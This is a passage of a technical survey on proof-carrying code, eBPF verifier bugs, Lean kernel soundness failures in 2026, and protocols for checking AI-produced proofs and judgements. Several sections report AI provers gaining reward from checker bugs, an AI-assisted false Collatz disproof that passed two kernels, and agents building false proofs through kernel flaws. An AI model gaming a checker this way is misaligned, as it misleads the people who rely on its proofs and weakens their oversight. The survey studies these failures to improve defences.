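The conditions were also favourable. None of the four filters had a loop, and the longest had 47 instructions. The same two people wrote the filters, the policy and the checker, so nobody was trying to get an unsafe filter accepted. When their theorem prover, which they describe as a toy, got stuck on a proof, they added another axiom about arithmetic, for example that a number greater than 0 is also greater than or equal to 0. Necula wrote in his 1997 paper that they chose their arithmetic rules "a bit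 haphazardly" and added more as needed. That does no harm when the producer and the host are the same cooperative people. Otherwise, only the host can be allowed to add axioms, because a single false axiom might let a producer prove a false safety predicate.

### What an accepted program may still do

In proof-carrying code, the prover sends the host a program, which the host then runs, so the prover can affect the host in any way the policy permits. For example, a packet filter that satisfies Necula and Lee's policy can still discard every packet its user is waiting for.

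The policy also covers only what the abstract machine describes, which is memory, registers and the position in the program. That machine has no pipeline, cache, timing or interrupts, so reading a permitted address on it is always safe and has no duration. On a real processor, a read is faster if the data is in the cache. A program can therefore leak a secret through its choice of which permitted addresses to read, if another program can time its own reads afterwards. The safety theorem is still true because it is about the abstract machine, but researchers have since built working attacks that use caches and other hardware details the machine leaves out.

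A host can adopt a stricter policy, as long as it can write the policy down. *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felten, 2001) shows how to require that a program hand back control after at most K instructions, hold no more than a fixed number of locks, copy all its output to a log, or forward only packets that it has received. For the rule about K instructions, the paper adds an imaginary register to the abstract machine. The register starts at K, goes down by one with each instruction, and returns to K whenever the program calls one of the host's functions. The machine gets stuck if the register reaches zero, so the proof has to show that this never happens.

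Necula's later textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code*, which has the same title as his 1997 paper, gives an example of a privacy policy. A program may read local files and send data over the network, but it may not send anything after reading a file. The safety predicate keeps a history of the program's calls, and the producer must prove that no "send" ever follows a "read". The rule is deliberately crude. It blocks even data unrelated to the file, so nobody has to trace where the data came from. Necula writes that, in principle, a host could use proofs to enforce any policy that an interpreter could enforce by checking a program as it runs.

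More elaborate policies give the host's designers more chances to make a mistake. If a policy's axioms contradict one another, a producer can prove anything from them, and the host will accept every program. Appel and Felten show how such problems can arise, using a policy from Special J, a Java compiler that Necula and Lee helped write. Programs under this policy can request more memory from the host while they run. But the policy treats "readable" as a fixed property of each address, so memory that a program receives later counts as having been readable from the start.

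The policy is consistent as it stands. Appel and Felten then imagine that a later designer adds two rules:

- a program may not exit until at least 30 words of memory are readable;
- the host guarantees that a program can obtain at least 100 words by asking for them.

The designer wants programs to request memory before they exit. Under this policy, however, memory words that will be readable later already count as readable, so a program that exits immediately without requesting memory has a valid proof of safety.

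Appel and Felten recommend describing the host's state explicitly in a logic that people already trust, then proving each rule of the policy as a theorem about that description. A policy that passes this test cannot contradict itself, but it may still be one that nobody wanted or that no program can satisfy.

### Shrinking the trusted base

The five pages of C in the 1996 system covered only the proof checker. The host also had to trust the program that computes safety predicates, because an error in that program would lead the host to check a proof of the wrong formula. In a later commercial system for Java programs, that component alone was 23,000 lines of C. According to Necula's textbook chapter, the policy for Java's types also had about 150 proof rules, each of which had to be sound.

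*Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) removes both of these from the trusted base. The host still trusts only a small general-purpose logic with a few axioms of arithmetic, a checker for that logic, a description of the processor's instructions, and the safety policy. The description specifies which machine states can follow which. To add a policy, the host deletes the steps it wants to forbid. For example, it can allow a load instruction to have a next state only if the address is readable. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state.

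The producer must prove this directly from the definitions. Rules about types, which earlier systems accepted without proof, become lemmas that the producer must prove and send along. If a lemma is wrong, its proof fails and the host rejects the program.

Appel's description of the Sparc processor used 1,035 lines of logic to say how numbers in memory encode instructions, and about 600 more to say what each instruction does. He thought a better translation could halve the 1,035 lines. Roughly 1,600 lines of logic replaced 23,000 lines of C, though the two counts are not really comparable. The proofs were already about 30,000 lines long, but the host did not have to trust any of them.

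His description also left out part of the processor, including its floating-point instructions. This omission is much less worrying than Necula and Lee's omission of the cache. The policy treats every instruction missing from the description as illegal, so the host may reject a safe program but will not accept a dangerous one because of the omission. If the description instead leaves out an effect of a permitted instruction, the host accepts programs that use that effect.

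A smaller trusted base means more work for the producer. Necula concedes in his textbook chapter that his verifier is more complex than Appel's and "somewhat less trustworthy", but points out that it requires less of producers and has handled very large programs. Appel's group was still working out how to deal with data that a program changes after creating it, which had held them up for more than a year. Supporting software that ran alongside the untrusted program, such as the part that reclaims unused memory, stayed in the trusted base until somebody turned it into code that the host could check.

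Proving things about the machine code itself also has the advantage that nobody has to trust a compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for working with finished programs instead of source code. The two companies used AI models and human experts, working together, to produce a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers.

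### Finding the proofs

Necula and Lee named the difficulty of generating proofs automatically as one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. No algorithm can find a proof of safety for every safe program. Producers can make a program easier to prove safe by adding run-time checks, such as testing an address before using it, but the checks sacrifice some of the speed that proof-carrying code was meant to provide.

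Loops were the main problem because a loop may run any number of times, so the host can't work backwards through it as it did through the seven-line program. The host needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. In a loop that adds up a list, for instance, the invariant might be that one register points to a valid list and another holds a whole number. The proof has to show that the invariant is true before the first pass, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies every memory access is safe.

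Checking an invariant is routine, but somebody has to think of it first. Necula and Lee tried one program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum for network packets. It ran twice as fast as the kernel's own version, and the host checked its proof in 3.6 milliseconds. But their system couldn't find the loop's invariant, so they wrote it by hand. In his 1997 paper, Necula doubted that proving programs safe in this way would ever work for programs of realistic size.

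He expected more from *certifying compilers*, which produce a proof along with the machine code. In a type-safe language, the compiler already tracks what kind of value each register holds at each point, and an invariant often needs to contain nothing more. In his textbook chapter, he reports that compilers can supply such invariants surprisingly easily. This made proofs automatic for properties that the language already guaranteed, such as memory safety, but helped much less with other properties a host might want to verify.

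The idea has since returned to packet filters. eBPF, the successor to BPF in Linux, lets users run small programs inside the kernel for purposes such as networking and monitoring. The kernel analyses each program before running it, without help from the producer, and rejects any program it can't show to be safe. To keep the analysis fast, the kernel tracks a range of possible values for each quantity separately, so it rejects some safe programs.

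*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example in which a program writes two pieces of data in sequence into an 800-byte buffer. If the first piece takes up 300 bytes, the program allows at most 500 for the second, so the second can never go past the end of the buffer. The kernel tracks that the second piece starts between byte 0 and byte 800, and that its length is between 0 and 800. It doesn't track that the two numbers never add up to more than 800, so it calculates that the second piece might end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

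In *Prove It to the Kernel*, Sun and Su (2025) have the kernel request a proof at this point. The kernel writes a formula describing the failure it needs to rule out, in this case that the starting point is between 0 and 800 but the second piece ends after byte 800. It passes the formula to cvc5, an untrusted solver that runs outside the kernel. If the failure is impossible, cvc5 can return a proof that the formula contradicts itself. The kernel checks the proof and continues its analysis.

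The example's certificate has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps only deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The rest show that the starting point plus 800 minus the starting point is 800, and that 800 is not greater than 800. Sun explains in an early conference abstract that the time to check a proof grows only in proportion to its length, which matters because the kernel has to wait for the result.

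In a related project, Proof-Carrying BPF, the compiler prepares the certificates in advance. Cai and colleagues report that the two projects have led the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

The solver needs no human help because the formula the kernel gives it covers only a single path through the program and a fixed number of bits. There are therefore only finitely many cases, and nobody has to invent an invariant. The kernel's own analysis still does most of the verification and remains in the trusted base.

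The checker is also bigger than it was in 1996. Sun and Su's has about 5,000 lines of C and must handle 50 proof rules. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it and wrote a replacement, Keel, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is contradictory. Keel runs inside the kernel and is 1.3 times as fast as Sun and Su's checker. Its users must still trust the part of Linux that writes the formula, the C compiler, and the descriptions of the C language and the kernel's functions that the proof about Keel depends on.

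AI models have made much longer proofs practical. Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of C, took about 20 person-years of expert work. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues combine language models with automatic proof search to reduce this kind of labour. The largest result so far comes from Anthropic and a company called Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

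The libraries in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding large numbers of automatically generated inputs to small test programs that call each library. Claude turned these tests into theorems. A test shows that a program did not crash on the inputs tried, while the theorem covers every input up to a certain size.

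EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs of less than 64 megabytes. They show that each program ends normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. They apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so anything the model omits is outside the guarantee, as the cache was in 1996. They also apply only to the test programs, so another program that calls the same library differently would need its own proof.

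OpenNET's Russian report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a program of 18,000 instructions that needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or some 33 lines per instruction. Nobody could read all 180 million lines of proof, but that isn't necessary if the theorems are the right ones and the proof checker, Rocq, works. Proofs of this length probably wouldn't suit a kernel that has to check them in a few milliseconds whenever it loads a program. But they show that finding a proof is no longer the obstacle it was for Necula and Lee, whose longest filter had 47 instructions.

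Trying to prove the theorems also showed where they were false. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the OSS-Fuzz tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

In *The proof is in the spec*, a post on a verification company's blog, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the program. For most of the libraries, Claude could start from "does not crash", a requirement that makes sense for almost any software, but a library can meet it and still return the wrong answer every time. For the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib, Claude proved that the code does what it should, which a published standard, RFC 1950, had already defined.

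## How proof checkers have failed in use

Necula and Lee's checker faced no hostile producers, but later checkers have had harder tests. Attackers have tried to take over computers by getting unsafe programs past the checker in the Linux kernel. AI companies train models by rewarding them for each proof that Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, accepts. Both checkers have accepted inputs they should have rejected.

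### Where attacks can come from

Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, names four parts of a proof-carrying system that an attacker can target.

- The policy may permit too much. Vanegue warns against letting a program run its own data as instructions, because it can then write itself new code.
- The memory model describes how a computer stores numbers and addresses. The one for CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, did not cover numbers stored in an unusual number of bits, such as 31.
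- The machine abstraction omits details of the processor, as Necula and Lee's omitted the cache.
- The formal system, or logic, usually doesn't count how often a proof uses a fact. A program may therefore be able to do extra work without making its proof invalid.

A proved program can still perform unintended computation, which Vanegue calls a "weird machine". He explains where attacks could come from but reports no actual ones. He recommends combining proofs with cryptographic signatures, but Necula and Lee had already pointed out that an attacker can sign an unsafe program.

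Vanegue also assumes in his list that the checker itself works. In practice checkers have bugs, and many of the known failures are bugs in the checker. The others come from differences either between the model and the real machine or between the formal statement and what people meant. Vanegue's points about the memory model and machine abstraction belong to the first of these two groups. His points about the policy and the logic belong to the second, since extra computation matters only if the policy should have forbidden it.

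### Faults in the Linux checker

Linux's eBPF is probably the most widely used descendant of Necula and Lee's idea. Its checker, called the verifier, estimates the possible values of each number in a program in five ways. Four are ranges, one signed and one unsigned for all 64 bits, and another such pair for the lower 32. The fifth records which bits are known. The verifier uses each estimate to tighten the others, and for years nobody had proved that the rules for doing this were sound.

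In March 2020, at the hacking contest Pwn2Own, Manfred Paul used an error in these rules to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user account. The verifier calculated the range of a number's lower half from the lower halves of its smallest and largest possible values. This is like concluding that a number between 1 and 11 must end in 1 because 1 and 11 both do. Because the resulting range was too narrow, the verifier could approve an out-of-bounds memory access. The developers removed the faulty rule within two weeks.

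Researchers found similar errors in later versions. By default, most major Linux distributions now prevent ordinary users from loading eBPF programs, so the verifier mainly protects against mistakes by administrators.

Santosh Nagarakatte, who also worked on the proof checker Keel, and colleagues at Rutgers University translated the range rules from the kernel's source code into logical formulas and had a computer check them. They found bugs in several older kernel versions and proved that the range analysis in a 2022 version is sound. The proof does not cover the rest of the verifier.

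### Lean's summer of 2026

A person or an AI model writes a Lean proof in a fairly readable form. Lean's front end translates it into complete detail, and a smaller program called the kernel checks every step. The front end can also run *metaprograms*, code that comes with a proof and automates parts of it. If a bug lets somebody prove False, a statement that can never be true, they can use it to prove any other statement, so one bug in the kernel can undermine every guarantee.

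Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to trick the system. It advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

The Lean developers released version 4.32.1 on 22 July 2026 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean 2026). A malicious metaprogram could make the kernel accept a false theorem, but only if it ran in the same process. The developers pointed out that such a program could already cheat in cruder ways.

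Three days later Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written kernel that people use as a second check.

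skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account at length. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. An hour is impressively fast, but the false proof had been public for three days by then.

The bug concerned nested types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. When Lean's kernel processed one of these definitions, it could drop part of it unchecked. Lean's front end does check that part, but a metaprogram can send a definition straight to the kernel. Nanoda, the other kernel, also checked that part but lacked a different check elsewhere. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and a fix was available a week before the Lean report. Kumar's proof passed both kernels because the old version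 of nanoda wrongly accepted the part that Lean's kernel skipped.

Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. A public bug report helps users protect themselves, but a prover can also learn from it what an outdated checker will miss.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more problems that the company's internal models had found. The fixes came out in Lean 4.33.1 on 21 August and were included in Lean 4.34.0 on 14 September.

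One problem was in how the kernel stored equalities between expressions. If it had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it also recorded that A equals C. This inference is valid, but the kernel's direct test can miss some true equalities, so the result for A and C depended on what the kernel had checked earlier. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to build two different false proofs. The kernel now stores only the pairs it has tested.

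Another problem was in how the kernel checked whether an expression was a proposition. If it couldn't determine this because the expression was malformed, it treated the expression as a non-proposition instead of rejecting it, which allowed the kernel to skip a safety rule.

The last problem was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for Lean programs. The runtime keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object, and a specially constructed input could make that count overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, the resulting corruption could lead to a proof of False.

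The faults affected the three main kernels differently:

| Fault in the official kernel or its runtime | First fixed | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a nested type | 28 July | Free of this bug, but older versions had another that the same proof exploited | Affected |
| Remembered equalities | 21 August | Rejected both false proofs | Not reported |
| Test for propositions | 21 August | Accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected |
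| Counter overflow | 21 August | Unaffected | Not reported |

The developers describe the Collatz bug as an error in the program, not in Lean's underlying logic. Several of these faults involve features added to the kernel in the current generation of Lean for convenience or speed, including nested types and a faster way to extract part of a structure. Bugs in old releases of GMP, a library Lean uses for fast arithmetic on large numbers, could also make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean stopped using those releases in version 4.33.1.

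Lean's developers also added checks in case other bugs remain. For example, the kernel now checks certain rules that it generates itself and used to trust.

### Rewarding a model for accepted proofs

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce more of whatever earns a reward. When accepted proofs earn the reward, training also becomes a search for inputs that the checker wrongly accepts.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean's front end. In versions before 4.20.0, a command that searches for a useful proof step could report success even though no theorem had passed the kernel's normal check, and the usual warning about an incomplete proof did not appear. At least three published solutions from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, benefited from this bug. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a benchmark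 that includes olympiad problems, and two were for problems in PutnamBench, which draws on a university competition.

The three proofs show that a prover can benefit from a bug that nobody asked it to look for. They do not show that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since reinforcement learning favours whatever earns reward, whether or not it is a real proof. Three cases are also too few to establish the conclusion of Ammanamanchi and colleagues that provers trained this way will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward.

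### Comparator

Lean's developers built Comparator to check proofs from people or models that might cheat. The user writes the theorem, without a proof, in a trusted challenge file. According to the tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, it then works as follows:

1. It compiles the challenge and the submission separately, each in a *sandbox* that restricts which files the running code can change.
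2. It exports both results as plain data, so that no code from the submission can run during the later steps.
3. It checks that the submitted theorem matches the challenge and that every definition the theorem depends on is the same in both.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms on a permitted list, which usually contains Lean's three standard ones.
5. It runs the submission's definitions and proofs through the kernel again from the beginning, and through nanoda as well if the user has turned on that option.

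*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Comparator to judge AI solutions to 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. The AI works in a container with no network access, and only the source text of its proof leaves the container, so altering its own copy of Lean has no effect on the verdict. A submission fails step 3 if it redefines a term to make the theorem trivial, and step 4 if it assumes the result. Because of step 5, a submission gains nothing by turning off the kernel during compilation.

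Comparator should also catch the bug that helped DeepSeek's model, because in step 5 the kernel has to accept the theorem itself. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues list that bug among the problems Comparator does not solve.

The user still has to trust the kernel, Comparator, the sandbox, the operating system, the hardware, the challenge file and the libraries that file imports. The check is also unreliable if the user has already compiled the submission outside the sandbox, because the submission's code could have altered the challenge. The sandbox has a known weakness, which users can guard against by following the documentation until Linux 7.1 fixes it.

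Comparator was safe from only one of July's two kernel bugs. The bug that Hulin found didn't affect it because it doesn't run the submission's code alongside the kernel. The Lean project acknowledged that Comparator did not stop the other bug, which was behind the Collatz disproof, because the proof data itself triggered it.

Different tools can also give different results for the same proofs. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) originally used another tool, SafeVerify, to judge AI proofs of 492 conjectures about number sequences. SafeVerify accepted Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to 147 of them. When Adamczewski rechecked the model's submissions with Comparator, Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two solutions that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources, so the total fell to 144.

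### Gaps between model and machine

A proof checker can apply its rules correctly and still approve a dangerous program if the rules don't accurately describe the machine that runs it. The Linux verifier approved such programs because its rules left out speculative execution. To save time, a modern processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts on the next instructions before it has checked the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it read may stay in the cache and leak through timing.

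Suppose a program reads an array entry only after testing that its position is within bounds. The read is safe on every path the program can really take, so the verifier accepts it. But if the processor wrongly guesses the result of the test, it can briefly read beyond the end of the array. In January 2018 Jann Horn of Google showed that eBPF programs could use this effect to read the kernel's private memory. The verifier's model did not include wrong guesses, so even applying its rules perfectly would not have revealed the problem.

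The kernel's developers first had the verifier add instructions that keep an array index within bounds even when the processor wrongly predicts which path the program will take. They later extended the verifier's analysis to cover some of these mispredicted paths. Researchers found gaps in these defences in 2021.

Proofs about Lean programs assume that Lean's runtime works. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tests this assumption on a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of their theorems states that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Claude was asked to look for bugs in the code after the proofs and documentation had been removed, so that it would not know the code was verified.

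In more than 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in the runtime, where the calculation of how much memory to reserve could overflow and give a number far too small. Every program that used this part of the runtime depended on the faulty calculation. Claude also found a way to crash the part of the library that reads archive files. The proofs seem to have worked very well where they applied, but they did not cover the code that contained these two bugs.

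A runtime fault can also affect what Lean reports about proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. The security company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. It was in a function that extracts part of a text, not in the kernel. The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 list a fix for a mismatch between the function's formal definition and the code that runs.

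### Statements that do not mean what they seem to

Even when a proof is valid and the checker and the machine both work, the theorem can differ in meaning from what its readers think it means. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives an example in which a file redefines the plus sign as multiplication. Lean then correctly accepts "1 + 0 = 0", and its standard tools display the theorem in that form. Comparator would detect that the submission's plus sign differs from the one in the challenge, but it cannot check whether the challenge itself expresses what its author meant.

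Errors in formal statements are common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic tests on 13 versions of five benchmarks for AI provers, with about 10,000 problems in all, many of them appearing in more than one version. The tests produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked demonstration of a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Half of these demonstrated defects concerned axioms in a single benchmark. The other warnings may or may not point to real errors.

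Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and division by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change meaning without visible sign. In one problem, the assumptions contradicted each other, which made every conclusion provable.

Some defects in a problem's statement make it impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 defective problems that two AI provers had failed to solve. After they corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A statement that is easier to prove than the intended one is a more serious error for anyone who relies on the proof. Harmonic's system Aristotle settled Problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the version it proved was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle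 found a trivial proof.

A prover that tries many statements will tend to succeed on the ones that are easier than intended, even if it has no intention to cheat. Suppose 2 per cent of the statements in a collection are weaker than intended, and a prover can prove 90 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the correct ones. About 16 per cent of its accepted proofs will then be of faulty statements, about eight times their share of the collection.

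The risk is greater when the prover supplies part of the statement. Comparator's documentation gives the example of a challenge to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, with a blank for the answer. A solver could fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and then prove that the hypothesis is true if and only if it is true. Comparator would accept this, so the documentation says that somebody or something else must always review such answers.

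AI models can help with the review, but only as a first filter. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent of the known errors in a set of formal statements, but only 24 per cent of the errors it reported were real. A second kernel does not help find such errors, because it checks the same formal statement as the first.

### One proof against two checkers

The record on faults in the checker itself is somewhat encouraging. Lean's kernel is much smaller than the front end and libraries used with it. The developers fixed the Collatz bug within an hour of the report. AI models are now finding bugs that people had missed for years. Lean also has a public "arena" for independently written kernels, where a disagreement between two kernels can reveal a bug in either.

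How much a second kernel helps depends on where the faulty proofs come from. Suppose two kernels each wrongly accept one in a thousand of the mistaken proofs that honest users submit. If their errors are independent, both accept only about one in a million. But a prover that is trying to cheat can search for a single proof that triggers a bug in each kernel, and if it finds one, both kernels will accept that proof every time.

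Kumar's disproof did this by exploiting two unrelated bugs. A second kernel still made the forgery harder, and an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it. But multiplying the two kernels' error rates greatly overstates the protection against a capable prover. The kernels' errors are also not fully independent. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its developers had adapted the affected code from the official kernel, and nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited the test for propositions. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

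Fast repairs are also weak evidence of how many bugs are left. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain why for programs in general. One working exploit shows that a program is unsafe, but no list of failed attacks can show that it is safe, because that claim covers every possible input. Only a proof can show that. Some checkers have such a proof, including Candle, which Kumar's company uses, and Keel. Mario Carneiro and others are working on one for lean4lean, but the unfinished parts include nested types, the source of the Collatz bug.

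*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post from September 2026, records a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas. Max bets that within a year somebody will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator, and that experienced Lean users will need at least 48 hours to detect the flaw. He argues that reinforcement learning reliably produces models that cheat. He also points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found all the reported bugs by deliberately searching for them or came across some while cheating in training.

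Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks experts will notice quickly. The exported proof is only data, so they can safely examine it in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel is unlikely to get past all of them. For example, Lean immediately reports an error if Kumar's faulty definition is written out as ordinary source code and given back to it. Reviewers did spot the cheating in the Collatz proof.

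This defence depends on someone having a reason to examine the proof. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts experts within hours, but a routine safety proof for a software library probably would not. Thomas himself worries about a small trick hidden in a very large proof.

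## Theory and experiments with AI models as provers

Lean and the Linux verifier check claims written in a formal language, but many claims about an AI model's work have no formal statement. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model drafting a long contract, where a lawyer's opinion determines whether each clause is acceptable. An interactive proof would help if it let the lawyer judge only a few clauses instead of all of them. Whether that is possible depends on how the lawyer's answers determine the verdict on the whole contract.

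### Questions to a black box

The theory treats the lawyer as an oracle. The prover claims that a known procedure, which may query the oracle many times, gives a certain output. For example, the procedure might query the lawyer about each of 10,000 clauses and approve the contract if every answer is yes. A proof system *relativizes* if its guarantees hold for every oracle. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, which considers an interactive proof irrelevant to AI safety unless it relativizes.

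Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, does not relativize, which means it can fail when the computation and the verifier can both query an oracle, such as a lawyer's judgement. The theorem's proof relies on sumcheck, which needs a formula, and we have no formula for a lawyer's judgement. No other protocol can work for every oracle, because Richard Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that IP and PSPACE differ relative to almost every random oracle.

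*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) showed that cryptography does not help either. (The ROM is the random oracle model, in which cryptographers treat a hash function as a black box with random answers.) To see why, suppose the lawyer would reject exactly one clause of the contract, so the claim that the contract passes is false. A cheating prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if the lawyer approved every clause. The verifier would accept in that case, and it can notice the difference only by asking the lawyer about the bad clause.

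If the verifier queries 100 clauses out of 10,000, at least one clause has a 1 per cent chance or less of being queried. If that clause is the bad one, the cheating prover succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time. It does no more computing than the honest prover, so requiring soundness only against weak provers doesn't help. Barbara and colleagues prove this kind of limit for random oracles. They show that some procedures of t steps have no argument, even an interactive one, in which the number of verifier queries grows more slowly than t.

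### Procedures that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid this limit by considering only ε-robust procedures, whose output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose 10,000 people vote on a question, 5,200 say yes, and the procedure reports the majority. Changing 200 answers from yes to no would produce a tie, so the output tolerates up to 199 changes, or just under 2 per cent of the answers.

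If a procedure is 1 per cent robust, a record that supports a false output must contain wrong answers to more than 1 per cent of the questions. Each answer the verifier checks at random therefore has at least a 1 per cent chance of exposing the prover, and k checks all miss with probability at most 0.99ᵏ. That bound is 13 per cent for 200 checks and one in a million for 1,375, whether the procedure asks ten thousand questions or ten million. To reach one in a million, the verifier needs 132 checks at 10 per cent robustness and 13,809 at 0.1 per cent, which is more than the whole contract would take.

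Spot checks are not enough by themselves, because the prover also has to show that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. Chen and colleagues use an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long string and has to reject only if the string is far from every acceptable one. When no question depends on an earlier answer, their protocol works as follows:

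1. The prover runs the procedure and records every question and answer.
2. The prover and verifier carry out a proof of proximity about the record. At the end, the verifier names the entries it needs to read.
3. The prover sends those entries. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.
4. The prover uses the 2008 delegation protocol to show that these are the questions the procedure really asks.

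Steps 3 and 4 leave the prover almost no choice but to send entries from the true record. If the claim is false, robustness ensures that the true record is far from every record that would support the claim, so the proof of proximity almost certainly fails.

If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover first sends a short checksum for each level of questions, and the verifier works backwards through the levels. In a third version, which relies on cryptography, the prover commits to the record with a hash, proves that the record leads to the output, and reveals 2/ε random entries, or 200 if the robustness ε is 1 per cent.

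The table lists the resources each protocol uses, leaving out logarithmic factors and the length of each question. The input has length n, and the procedure has depth D and asks ℓ questions in d levels. The two statistically sound protocols accept a false claim with probability at most 2^−σ.

| Setting | Soundness | Verifier's time | Oracle queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one level of questions | Statistical | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε | D |
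| Robust, d levels | Statistical | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε | dD |
| Robust, any number of levels | Computational | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Computational | n | 1 | log n |

The statistically sound protocols save more of the lawyer's time than of the computer's. With a million questions (ℓ) and 1 per cent robustness (ε), εℓ is 10,000. The verifying computer's work still grows with the number of questions.

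In the theory, the honest prover can also query the oracle. Asking the lawyer every question would save no time, so in practice an AI model would have to predict the lawyer's answers. The verifier rejects after a single mismatch, so a model that predicts 99.9 per cent of the answers correctly would pass 1,375 random checks only about a quarter of the time. A verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but it would then need a larger sample.

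Robustness is also a demanding condition. Chen and colleagues argue that it is natural for human judgement, because people make mistakes and an output that depends on one answer means little. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or asking several people, but leave making this precise as an open problem. For some procedures, redundancy does not help. Suppose five lawyers judge each of the 10,000 clauses and the majority decides, but one bad clause is still enough to reject the contract. Changing three of the 50,000 answers, or 0.006 per cent, can reverse the result. With 1,001 lawyers per clause, the share is 0.005 per cent, so the procedure is no more robust.

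Spot checks can also fail when a vote is close. If only 4,999 of the 10,000 people had said yes, a prover could claim a majority by falsifying two answers, and spot checks would probably miss both. For a simple vote, the verifier can demand proof of at least 5,200 recorded yeses. If a sample then shows that fewer than 200 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, yes really does have a majority. For a more complicated procedure, it may be hard to tell how many errors would change the output without running the procedure.

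### Polynomials and signatures

The protocol in the last row of the table requires the oracle's answers to follow a polynomial of low degree, which the verifier may query at any point, but makes no assumption about the procedure. The prover commits to one polynomial, G, that lists the questions and another, F, that lists the answers. The prover also proves that these answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier then picks a random point u, asks the oracle about G(u) and compares its answer with F(u).

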